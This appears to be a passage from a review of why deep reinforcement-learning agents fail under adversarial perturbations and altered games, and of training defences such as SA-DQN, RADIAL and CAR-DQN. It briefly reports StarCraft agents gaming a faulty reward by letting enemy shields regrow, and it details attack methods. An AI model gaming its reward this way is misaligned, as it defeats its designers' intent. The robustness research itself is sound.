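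A team can also learn the wrong behaviour because the reward is faulty. SMAC originally rewarded agents for damaging enemy shields, and some shields grow back. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's creators, recalls that agents let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. This is a separate problem from overfitting, because the agents had correctly learned what earned the most reward and would have done the same in any battle that rewarded them the same way.

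## Why do these failures occur?

Researchers have looked for causes in how networks respond to small input changes, the narrow experience agents train on, the features agents rely on, and the limited information a few training levels provide about new ones. Experiments support each explanation, but mostly for one kind of failure.

### Near-linear networks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because image classifiers behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions add up, as in the earlier arithmetic for FGSM. They also used this to explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Earlier accounts had instead blamed overfitting and the nonlinearity of neural networks.

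*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on image classifiers. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

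This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but FGSM can still work if the slopes in neighbouring regions point in roughly the same direction. In the earlier comparison, PGD's repeated steps did no clear extra damage to Atari agents, which is weak evidence that the slopes do align. The evidence is weak because a single FGSM step had already removed most of the score, leaving PGD little more to remove.

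### Q-values that are almost equal

The action gap is the difference between the highest Q-value and the second highest. When this gap is small, a small shift in the network's output is more likely to change the agent's action.

Suppose a Pong agent will win a point in 50 steps if it moves now, or in 51 if it waits one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving is worth 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 and waiting is worth 0.99⁵¹ = 0.599, a gap of 0.006. If a perturbation lowers the first estimate by 0.004 and raises the second by 0.004, the agent waits, although each estimate has changed by less than 1%.

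The gap between the Q-values of different actions is small because a Q-value assumes the best possible play after the action, so one wasted step barely lowers it. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) points out that these small losses add up if the agent keeps choosing badly. An attacker who perturbs every frame can therefore cause a series of small errors that leave the paddle far from the ball.

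Small gaps between the values of actions can't explain every changed action. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, hitting it might be worth 0.6 and missing it −1, a gap of 1.6. Lin and colleagues' timed attack succeeded at such a moment, so the network's output must also be very sensitive to changes in the pixels.

Training can change an agent's preferred action when two actions have similar estimated values. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) gives an example in which training raises the two estimates in turn. Each update makes the estimate it raises the higher of the two, so the preferred action switches every time.

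Standard training may also estimate small gaps poorly. It minimises the squared error of the value estimates, which may push errors towards a similar size in every situation. An error of 0.01 is harmless where the gap is 1.6, but can make the agent choose the wrong action where the gap is 0.006. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes this as a possible reason why large differences in gap size harm learning, and says that the explanation needs further tests.

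Training the network to keep the gaps wide can distort its value estimates. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), one defence requires a gap of 1 even where the natural Q-values differ by less, and the defended network consistently overestimated its future reward in an episode of Freeway. In *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), a milder change to the update rule widened DQN's gaps in Space Invaders and made its value estimates more realistic.

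### Harmful directions shared across frames and games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested whether a perturbation made for one frame also harms an agent in other frames. The agents were trained with double DQN on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one random frame and added it to every frame of a different episode, either of the same game or of another one. Random noise of the same overall size served as a control.

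The table shows the damage on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is its score when it always takes the worst action.

| Game | New perturbation for each frame | One perturbation from the same game | One perturbation from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
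| Crazy Climber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the Atari game James Bond, applying the same perturbation to every frame harmed the agent's play more than applying a new one to each frame. The new perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, while the repeated one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

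A linear policy shows how one perturbation can work in many frames. Such a policy scores each action by multiplying the inputs by that action's weights. Suppose an attacker adds a small multiple of the weights for "left" to the observation, and this raises the score for "left" by 1 and every other score by at most 0.2. The score for "left" then rises by at least 0.8 relative to every other action, whatever the frame shows. The attack does serious harm if "left" is a bad choice in many of the situations where the agent earns points.

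This argument applies to a single network, so it doesn't explain why a perturbation made for one game works in another. Korkmaz concludes that different Atari games contain similar "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose actions but can be altered by an attacker with a very small change. The perturbations also harmed agents trained to resist attacks. One from an ordinary Crazy Climber agent reached 0.66 on the damage scale against a Pong agent trained this way.

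The sharing is only partial. The table uses the more consistent of two methods for computing perturbations. With the other method, a perturbation from another game reached 0.97 in Pong and 0.92 in Road Runner, but less than 0.04 in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot, which is no more than random noise reached. All the agents also belonged to the DQN family, so some of the similarity may come from the networks instead of the games.

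During the ring attack, KataGo receives the true position and predicts a win with high confidence for most of the game. Its error is stable rather than a close decision that a small change could reverse, so sensitivity to tiny changes explains the attack poorly.

### An agent trains mostly on its own route

As an agent improves, it visits fewer of the situations that its earlier mistakes led to, so its training data becomes less varied. DQN's random actions add only a little variety. If it has six actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, it has a 1 in 60 chance at each step of taking any particular action other than the one it prefers. The chance of it taking a specific sequence of five such actions is about 1 in 780 million.

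Even rare mistakes matter in a long game. An agent with a 0.1% chance of making a serious error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the error leads to a situation the agent rarely encountered in training, its next choice is less reliable and may take it even further from familiar situations.

Some situations never appear in the training data, however much an agent explores. Witty and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent must move right at every step, so it can never reach the top left corner from its starting point. An agent that stores a separate value for each cell could learn the correct value of every cell it can reach and still learn nothing about that corner. A neural network also produces values for unfamiliar situations, but training doesn't check those values.

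Experiments on the Atari game Amidar give direct evidence that narrow experience causes failures, because random starts improved the agent's performance without any change to the network design. When one enemy was moved along its path, the agent trained with 50 random opening actions earned nearly as much reward as one trained entirely on that version.

Narrow experience explains failures on perturbed frames much less well. Random noise of the same size also produces images that the agent has never seen, but it usually does little damage, so the direction of the change matters more than whether the image is new.

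### What self-play leaves out

In self-play, the opponent's choices also limit what a program experiences. Suppose a Go program estimates that an unusual plan has a 1% chance of winning and an ordinary move has a 50% chance. Its opponent is a copy that makes the same estimates, so neither side is likely to try the plan. If the 1% estimate is wrong, few training games will reveal the error. An adversary that trains against a frozen copy of the program is rewarded for whatever wins, including plans that the program rates as unlikely to win.

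The ring attack fits this account well because it begins with stones that look lost, and because training on ring positions was enough to defeat the original adversary in most games.

But new adversaries beat the retrained networks with slightly different rings, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise certain kinds of ring without learning a general way to judge whether a large group is safe. Its convolutional design can't be the whole explanation either, since a transformer had the same flaw.

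Self-play can also lose skills, as when a StarCraft agent forgets how to beat opponents it no longer meets.

### Features that merely accompany reward

An agent can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of a familiar image. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where it earned reward for moving to the right. A map of the pixels that influenced its actions highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures, all of which change as Sonic advances.

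An agent that could see only the scoreboard and timer also reached a training reward of 5,000. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard and timer with a black rectangle during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. This suggests that the scoreboard and timer caused some of the overfitting, but scores on unseen levels were still far below those in training.

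To isolate the effect, they built tasks in which only the observations change from level to level:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the true state of the game and θ is the level's number. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, while g_θ produces background features that depend on the level, and h joins the two. In one task, f produced 100 numbers and g_θ produced 1,000.

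A simplified example shows why training can't separate useful features from background ones. Suppose the state is a single number s and the correct action is 2s. The useful feature always equals s, but the background feature equals s in the training level and −s in a new one. The agent multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

Any two weights that sum to 2 give a perfect score in training. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, because the two features are identical in training, and it stops when each weight is 1. In the new level, the agent's action is then s − s = 0 in every state. Only weights of 2 and 0 would work in both levels, but they earn the same training reward as weights of 1 and 1.

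Song and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background features, so four times as many features about doubled the gap. They studied a linear control problem, not a video game.

They also trained networks on the background features alone, which forced them to memorise each level. The small network commonly used for Atari memorised 30 levels but not 50. A deeper network of the kind used with IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and an even larger one could not memorise 2. In the tests with both kinds of feature, the deeper networks did better on new levels. Witty and colleagues, by contrast, found that making parts of their Amidar network smaller improved generalisation somewhat. The experiments changed different things, so neither supports a general rule about network size.

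The Pong shortcut follows the same pattern, since the opponent's paddle moves with the ball throughout training. But a misleading cue can't explain every failure in an altered game. For example, removing the monkeys from Kangaroo also removed the agents' usual source of points.

### Uncertainty about which game it is

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that a game can be partly hidden from an agent even when the screen shows everything. A few training levels are consistent with many different rules for how new levels work, so the agent can't tell which rules apply.

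They demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. The game ends when the agent guesses correctly, and after each wrong guess it loses a point and guesses again from the same picture. In training, the best policy is to always give the correct answer on the first guess.

Suppose that, for a new picture, the training data supports "coat" with 90% probability and "shirt" with 10%. The table gives the average number of wrong guesses. The game stops after 20. This limit matters mainly in the first row and isn't applied in the others.

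| Policy | If it is a coat | If it is a shirt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "coat" | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Guess "coat" 90% of the time | 0.11 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Guess "coat" 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Guess "coat" 75% of the time | 0.33 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Guess "coat", then "shirt" if wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that remembers its guesses should try the categories from most to least likely, but an agent without memory does best by choosing at random. If it guesses a category with probability π, it needs 1/π guesses on average when that category is correct. The best policy therefore minimises the sum of p/π over the categories, where p is the probability that each is correct, so π should be proportional to the square root of p. For two categories with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should guess the first 75% of the time and the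 second 25%.

Standard training doesn't produce this hedging because it leaves no uncertainty about the training pictures. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On new ones, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the game ended. Two variants performed as well as the DQN agent in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other eliminated wrong answers.

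The safest action may not be the best one in any of the possible games. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in game A or game B. Pressing the left button earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, pressing the right button loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B, and waiting earns nothing. In each game one of the buttons is the best choice, but pressing either loses half a point on average, so an agent that doesn't know which game it is in should wait.

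Actor-critic agents also choose actions at random, but they don't necessarily act more randomly when they are less certain. When a PPO agent was trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network. One possible reason is that a confident agent can keep walking into the same wall in a dead end, whereas random moves would eventually get it out.

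This account explains why an error by the network can ruin a whole game, but not why the network makes the error. It best fits failures in altered games, but it may also apply to KataGo, which did not use a move to save its ring of stones because it overestimated its chance of winning.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ask whether fragility comes from the task or from training. They consider only perturbations that don't change which action is best. This excludes cases such as the grid game described earlier, where the best move differs from cell to cell. For the perturbations they consider, theory shows that the best policy in ordinary play is also the best under attack.

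Even if a policy can be both strong and robust, training may not find it. Li and colleagues argue that training stops at a policy that no small adjustment improves, and that such policies are often fragile. In their tests, Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, scored 5,381 after ordinary training but −3,107 under the strongest of six attacks. Training against an attacker produced a policy that scored 1,709 normally and 1,648 in the worst case. These results fit the claim that ordinary training ends at fragile policies, but they don't show that a network can learn a strong and robust policy in practice, because neither method found one.

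A world model adds more places where an agent could fail. It is a network that compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change, so that the agent can train on imagined sequences. In *ARB4WM* (June 2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested four agents based on Dreamer, a well-known world-model design, on 20 simulated control tasks. They altered the images with five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent. The table shows in how many of the 80 agent-task pairs each attack did the most damage.

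| Aim of the attack | Times it did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 32 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Shift the action probabilities away from normal | 12 |
| Move the internal state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Make the internal state disagree with the model's prediction | 4 |

The two attacks on the world model were the most harmful in only 8 of the 80 cases, but they were still much more harmful than random noise. Averaged over perturbation sizes, Dreamer's success rate on robot-arm tasks was 92% under random noise and 55% under the attack on the model's predictions.

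These counts show which aim leads an attacker to the most harmful perturbation, but they don't prove that the critic is the weakest part of the agent. All five attacks change the same image, which passes through the same network before it reaches the actor and the critic. A perturbation designed to lower the critic's estimate can therefore also disrupt the actor's choice.

Attacking the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacking the second half when the same number of frames were altered. The paper attributes this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But an early mistake also leaves the simulated body in a bad position for longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

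### One cause or several?

All these agents fail because training tests their behaviour only in the situations it produces. But this explanation is too general to predict which changes will hurt performance. It doesn't explain why random noise is mostly harmless when an equally small adversarial perturbation is not, or why one unfamiliar colour makes a Breakout agent fail when another barely affects it.

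The best explanation for failures on perturbed frames is the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, and small differences in estimated value between actions add to the problem. In the exploited Go programs, narrow self-play explains why the flaw went uncorrected, but not why the network keeps misjudging new kinds of ring after seeing so many. Failures in altered games have different causes. The Pong agents followed a misleading cue, while the Amidar agent had seen too few situations. A policy that never hedges against uncertainty can make either problem worse.

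Several causes can also combine in a single game. A perturbation may change the agent's action because two Q-values are close. The new action may then lead to a situation the agent rarely saw in training, where it repeats a mistake until it loses. None of these experiments measures how much of the lost score comes from each cause.

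## Can training make an agent resist perturbed observations?

If an agent loses because its network reacts too strongly to tiny changes in its input, training might make the network react less. Researchers have tried this since 2017. Some of the resulting Atari agents keep nearly their full score under attacks that reduce an ordinary agent's score to zero, although mostly when the perturbations are very small.

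### Retraining on perturbed frames

The simplest defence is to attack the agent while it trains, by perturbing some of the frames it learns from. In 2017, Kos and Song tried this on Pong with FGSM perturbations, and Behzadan and Munir tried it with DQN agents on several Atari games. According to Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir raised the agent's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, still far below a perfect 21.

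Even this gain disappeared under a stronger attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with half of the frames under attack, then tested them with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness level of an 8-bit image. The Pong agent lost every point under attack, and this training had lowered its score without an attack from 21 to 10. In Freeway, the agent scored 0 under attack, the same as an agent trained without attacks.

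One likely reason is that the agents were trained against weak attacks. FGSM computes each perturbation in a single step, and an agent can learn to withstand these perturbations while remaining vulnerable to others. Attacks during training also create a problem for agents that image classifiers don't have. A classifier still receives the correct label for every picture, but an agent under attack plays badly, so it rarely reaches the situations that good play leads to. A PPO agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, averaged 6 points in play without attacks after being attacked at every training step, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

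### Penalising changes in the policy

Zhang and colleagues instead trained the agent on unaltered observations and added a penalty for how far an attacker could shift its policy. They based the penalty on their upper limit on the damage an attack can do. That limit is proportional to D, the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause.

For a DQN agent, D is 1 if some perturbation changes the action and 0 otherwise, which gives training no gradient to follow. Their method for DQN, called SA-DQN, therefore works with the Q-values. Write a* for the action the agent prefers on the true frame s, and B(s) for the set of frames the attacker may show instead. The penalty for that frame is

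max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive number. Suppose "up" leads "down" by 2.5 to 2 on the true frame, but the worst perturbation changes these values to 2.2 and 2.3. The penalty is then 0.1, and training raises "up" relative to "down" on the perturbed frame. Once "up" leads by at least c even there, the penalty has no further effect.

SA-PPO applies the same idea to agents with continuous actions. For each joint i of a simulated body, the network outputs an average action μᵢ, and the agent samples around it with standard deviation σᵢ. The penalty is

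½ × max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ [(μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ]²

If a perturbation can move the average for a single joint from 0.2 to 0.5, and σ is 0.3, the average moves by one σ and the penalty is ½ × 1² = 0.5. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. D can be at most the square root of half the penalty, which here is also 0.5.

Both penalties depend on the worst perturbation of each training frame. A PGD search can miss that perturbation, which makes the penalty too small. Convex relaxation instead calculates an upper limit on the penalty, which may be too large but not too small. In Freeway, the SA-DQN agent trained with PGD scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 with one. The agent trained with convex relaxation scored lower without an attack, at 30.0, but the attack didn't reduce its score.

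SA-PPO worked best on Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 inputs. Ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the most damaging of five attacks, while SA-PPO scored 6,624 and 6,074. The gain was smaller on Hopper, where the strongest attack cut SA-PPO's score from 3,523 to 1,403, compared with an attacked score of 733 for ordinary PPO.

### RADIAL

SA-DQN asks for the same margin c whether the alternative action would be a disaster or nearly as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* introduced a method, RADIAL, that takes this difference into account. Its training loss is

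κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (adversarial loss)

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The adversarial loss uses a lower limit L and an upper limit U on each action's Q-value over all permitted perturbations. RADIAL calculates these by starting from the range of brightness each pixel could have and working out the resulting range at every layer of the network. If a is the action taken and G is the amount by which its Q-value exceeds that of another action y (or zero if it doesn't), the adversarial loss for DQN is

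Σ over y of G × max(0, U(y) − L(a) + G/2)

Suppose the agent goes up, with a Q-value of 2 and a lower limit of 1.6. Going down has a Q-value of 1 and an upper limit of 1.3, so G is 1 and the contribution to the loss is 1 × (1.3 − 1.6 + 0.5) = 0.2. Staying put has a Q-value of 1.9 and an upper limit of 2.3, so G is 0.1 and the contribution is 0.1 × (2.3 − 1.6 + 0.05) = 0.075. An attacker could make the agent stay much more easily than go down, but staying contributes less to the loss because it is nearly as good as going up, so the switch would do little harm.

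For PPO, RADIAL calculates an upper limit on the whole training loss under attack. The calculation uses the lowest probability an attacker could force on each action that turned out well, and the highest on each action that turned out badly. Training on this limit makes it harder for an attacker to steer the agent away from good actions or toward bad ones.

### Practising against a planning attacker

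SA-DQN and RADIAL consider one frame at a time, but an attacker can plan ahead. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training the learned attacker, SA-RL, from the same paper. While one learns, the other stays fixed. The aim is to find

max over policies π of min over attackers ν of V(π, ν)

where V is the agent's expected return when it follows π and the attacker follows ν. The alternation requires training a second network, and the agent only meets attacks that this network manages to learn. The robustly trained Ant agent described earlier, for example, held up against SA-RL but not against PA-AD.

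WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without the attacker and estimates the worst-case return directly. It first finds the set A(s′) of actions that some perturbation could make the agent choose in the next situation s′. The estimate W then follows the same pattern as a Q-value, except that it assumes the worst of these actions:

W(s,a) = r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′,a′)

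Suppose the reward r is 1 and γ is 0.9. In the next situation, an attacker limited to permitted perturbations could make the agent go up or down, with worst-case values of 5 and 2, but couldn't make it stay, which has a value of −4. The estimate uses the lowest value the attacker can force, so it is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Training combines this estimate with the ordinary one, so the agent favours actions that lead to situations where a forced mistake does little harm.

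### Scores on Atari

The table comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. SA-DQN and RADIAL were both trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and each score is an average over 20 runs. The PGD attack used ten steps on every frame. The last column shows the "greedy worst-case reward", which is estimated without running an attack. At each step, the program computes which actions a perturbation of up to 1/255 might cause and makes the agent take the one to which it assigns the lowest value.

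| Game | Training | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | Ordinary DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,197 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 1,345 |
| Freeway | Ordinary DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
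| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Road Runner | Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

Both methods prevent almost all the damage PGD does to an ordinary agent when the perturbations are no larger than those used in training, and they reduce performance in ordinary play little or not at all. RADIAL also performs well against perturbations three times that size.

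The SA-DQN agent in Road Runner is harder to judge because it kept 44,300 points under PGD but has a greedy worst-case score of 0. PGD may have missed a far more damaging attack, or the worst-case calculation may have included actions that no real perturbation could cause. RADIAL trains on the same kind of limits that this measure uses, so the measure probably favours RADIAL.

Surviving PGD at this budget isn't strong evidence for a defence either, because an A3C agent with no robust training also survived it in the same experiments. The agent kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points in Road Runner and a perfect score in Pong. The paper suggests that the agent's network design and the randomness of A3C training made it less sensitive. But its greedy worst-case scores were as bad as ordinary DQN's.

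### Can one policy be best with and without an attack?

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that robustness and ordinary performance usually don't conflict. Many researchers had inferred a conflict from an earlier proof by Zhang and colleagues that an agent under attack may have no policy that is best in every state. The 2024 paper assumes that no permitted perturbation makes a state look like one with a different best action. Under this assumption, an agent that always picks the best action for what it sees also picks the best action for the true state. The attacker can't lower its return, so the best policy in ordinary play is also the best one under attack.

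This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the assumption rules out attackers like the one in that proof. In the three-state ring that Zhang and colleagues used, the attacker could show the agent state 2 when it was in state 1, and the best actions in those states differ.

Li and colleagues show that exceptions to this assumption can occur only near states where two actions tie for best or where the true Q-values jump, and they argue that such states are rare in complex games. For Pong, the assumption seems reasonable at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Moving the ball changes several pixels by far more than one brightness level, so a perturbed frame still shows where the ball is. The assumption is less safe for a simulated body whose best action switches at some joint angle, because even a tiny perturbation can move the observed angle past that point. The two actions are often nearly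 equal in value there, so a single mistake does little harm, but an attacker can cause many of them.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) builds this restriction on the attacker into the definition of the problem. The proof then holds without an assumption about the game, but it doesn't cover attackers who break the restriction.

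Ordinary DQN training doesn't produce robust agents, which is puzzling if the best ordinary policy is robust. The 2024 paper attributes this to the way training measures error. DQN reduces its average error, which can be tiny even if every situation is close to one with a large error. For example, suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, with a spike of wrong Q-values every 0.01. If each spike is 0.00001 wide, the agent chooses wrongly in only 0.1% of situations. But no point is more than 0.005 from a spike, so an attacker who can shift the observation by up to 0.01 can always reach one. Training that reduces the largest error (the L∞ norm) would flatten the spikes.

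Nobody can calculate the largest error over all situations in an Atari game, so the method, CAR-DQN, approximates it on each batch of stored frames:

loss = Σᵢ αᵢ × max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of |rᵢ + γ max over a′ of Q(s′ᵢ,a′) − Q(ŝ,aᵢ)|

The part inside the bars is the usual DQN error, except that the network estimates the value of the action from the worst perturbed version of the frame. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for frames with larger errors.

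In Road Runner, this agent averaged 49,500 points without an attack and 48,230 under PGD at 1/255. In Bank Heist, RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN performed almost equally, all scoring between 1,312 and 1,350 with and without the attack. On the same hardware, training took about 14 hours for CAR-DQN, 12 for RADIAL, 20 for WocaR and 27 for SA-DQN.

Another test in the 2024 paper suggests that emphasizing the largest errors in a batch matters less than the theory implies. With equal weights on all frames, the Road Runner agent still scored 36,760 under attack, whereas one trained on the ordinary average error scored 0. Training on only the worst frame in each batch lowered the score to 24,540. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from searching for the worst perturbation of each frame, which SA-DQN also does, though differently.

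### What does robustness cost?

The Atari agents above lost little in ordinary play, but agents that control simulated bodies have lost much more when trained against an attacker. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. Training against the attacker lowered the score in ordinary play by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah.

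Whether robust training is worth the lower score without an attack depends on how often attacks happen. The ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 5,048 without an attack and −213 in the worst case, while the robust one scored 1,412 and 1,079. If an agent faces the worst attack in some episodes and none in the rest, the ordinary agent has the higher average score unless attacks occur in more than about 74% of episodes. The average is a poor guide, though, when a single failure would be catastrophic.

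According to Li and colleagues, the problem is that training stops at a policy that no small adjustment improves. A strong attacker creates many more of these "sticky" stopping points, because it can lower the reward for a half-learned improvement before the agent has learned enough to benefit. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength and mixes in ordinary training. They report that it consistently gives better results than training against the strongest attacker throughout.

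*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, January 2026) proposes adjusting the strength of an attack to the agent's situation. Its example is an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. In an open field, the attacker could hide almost everything and the agent could still recover. The same attack on the bridge would make crossing impossible, so the agent would learn nothing about how to cross. An attack of fixed strength is therefore likely to be too weak in the field or too strong on the bridge.

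Their rule is that the attack must leave part of the possible reward within reach. Write Q₀ for the best return available without an attack and Q₁ for the best available under the worst attack. The attack must leave the agent able to earn at least

Q₁ + α × (Q₀ − Q₁)

If crossing the bridge is worth 10 points normally and 0 under the worst attack, setting α to 0.3 means a well-adapted agent must still be able to earn 3. A network learns to predict the return at different perturbation sizes, and the program uses these predictions to choose the size. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α produced agents that resisted a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their ordinary performance. These agents did better than ones trained with fixed or randomly chosen budgets.

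Another approach is to change what the agent optimises. Maximising the worst-case return can make an agent too cautious, so *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents to limit regret, roughly the return they lose to an attack.

### Cleaning and detecting perturbed inputs

A defender can also process each observation before the network receives it. This avoids retraining but can remove information the agent needs.

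In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues used their RoAd-RL benchmark to compare such defences on the lunar lander and driving tasks described earlier. They tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, using six agents. For each combination, they measured the area under the curve of score against budget and divided it by the same area for the agent without an attack or defence. A value of 1 means no loss, and the value can fall below 0 because the lander can earn negative scores. The table shows three of the combinations.

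| Defence | Lander, DQN, FGSM | Lander, SAC, PGD | Driving, SAC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Median of the last five observations | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Added random noise | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clipping of unusual values | −0.47 to −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Detection and replacement | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

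In the table, SAC is an actor-critic method for continuous actions.

 The range given for clipping covers the DQN lander's results under both FGSM and PGD.

Averaging the last three observations helped the lander most, probably because it blurs the perturbations more than the lander's motion. Mohan and colleagues describe this defence as consistently strong, but it nearly halved the score of the SAC driving agent, which the attack hadn't harmed. The detector did even worse. It replaces any observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it didn't flag, so a false alarm leaves the agent acting on old information.

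Even the gains may be overstated, because the benchmark's attacks target the agent's network without accounting for the defence in front of it. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, might remove the gains. The agents also had very few inputs, and Mohan and colleagues suggest that rounding could suit images better, since it distorts a picture less than a handful of precise measurements. The benchmark doesn't yet include adversarial training, so it can't be used to rank these defences against RADIAL or CAR-DQN.

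More elaborate methods both clean the observations and train the agent. Li and colleagues (2025) describe one by Sun and Zheng (2024), which uses a diffusion model to clean each observation, infers the likely true state, and trains a deliberately pessimistic policy. The illusory attacks described earlier showed that detection also has limits.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

An agent's score under attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack is strong. Zhang and colleagues tested one SA-PPO agent on Hopper, where it scored 3,443 under an attack that changes its actions as much as possible but only 1,236 under one that first learns how valuable its actions are. PGD on Atari has a similar weakness to the first attack, because it only tries to change the agent's action, and the new action may be just as good. RADIAL's score in Freeway rose slightly under attack.

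To address such doubts, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps instead of ten against their best SA-DQN agents. The scores fell no further, which makes it less likely that PGD had stopped too early. But even with more steps, PGD doesn't account for how a perturbation will affect later states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* also cites 13 published defences for image classifiers that were broken by stronger attacks.

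Another weakness is that most of the Atari defences train for changes of a single brightness level out of 255, while the SEBA attack described earlier used eight. At five levels, RADIAL lost almost half its score in Road Runner and SA-DQN lost 93%. These losses reflect a weakness in the agents. No training helps once a perturbation has erased the ball from the screen, but five levels are far too few to do that.

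In 2023, Korkmaz tested robustly trained Atari agents on natural changes to the image, such as blur and rotation. These changes don't target any particular network, yet the robust agents coped worse with them than ordinary agents did. A slight rotation moves the edges of objects and so changes many pixels by far more than 1/255, which explains why robust training might not help, but not why it would make agents do worse.

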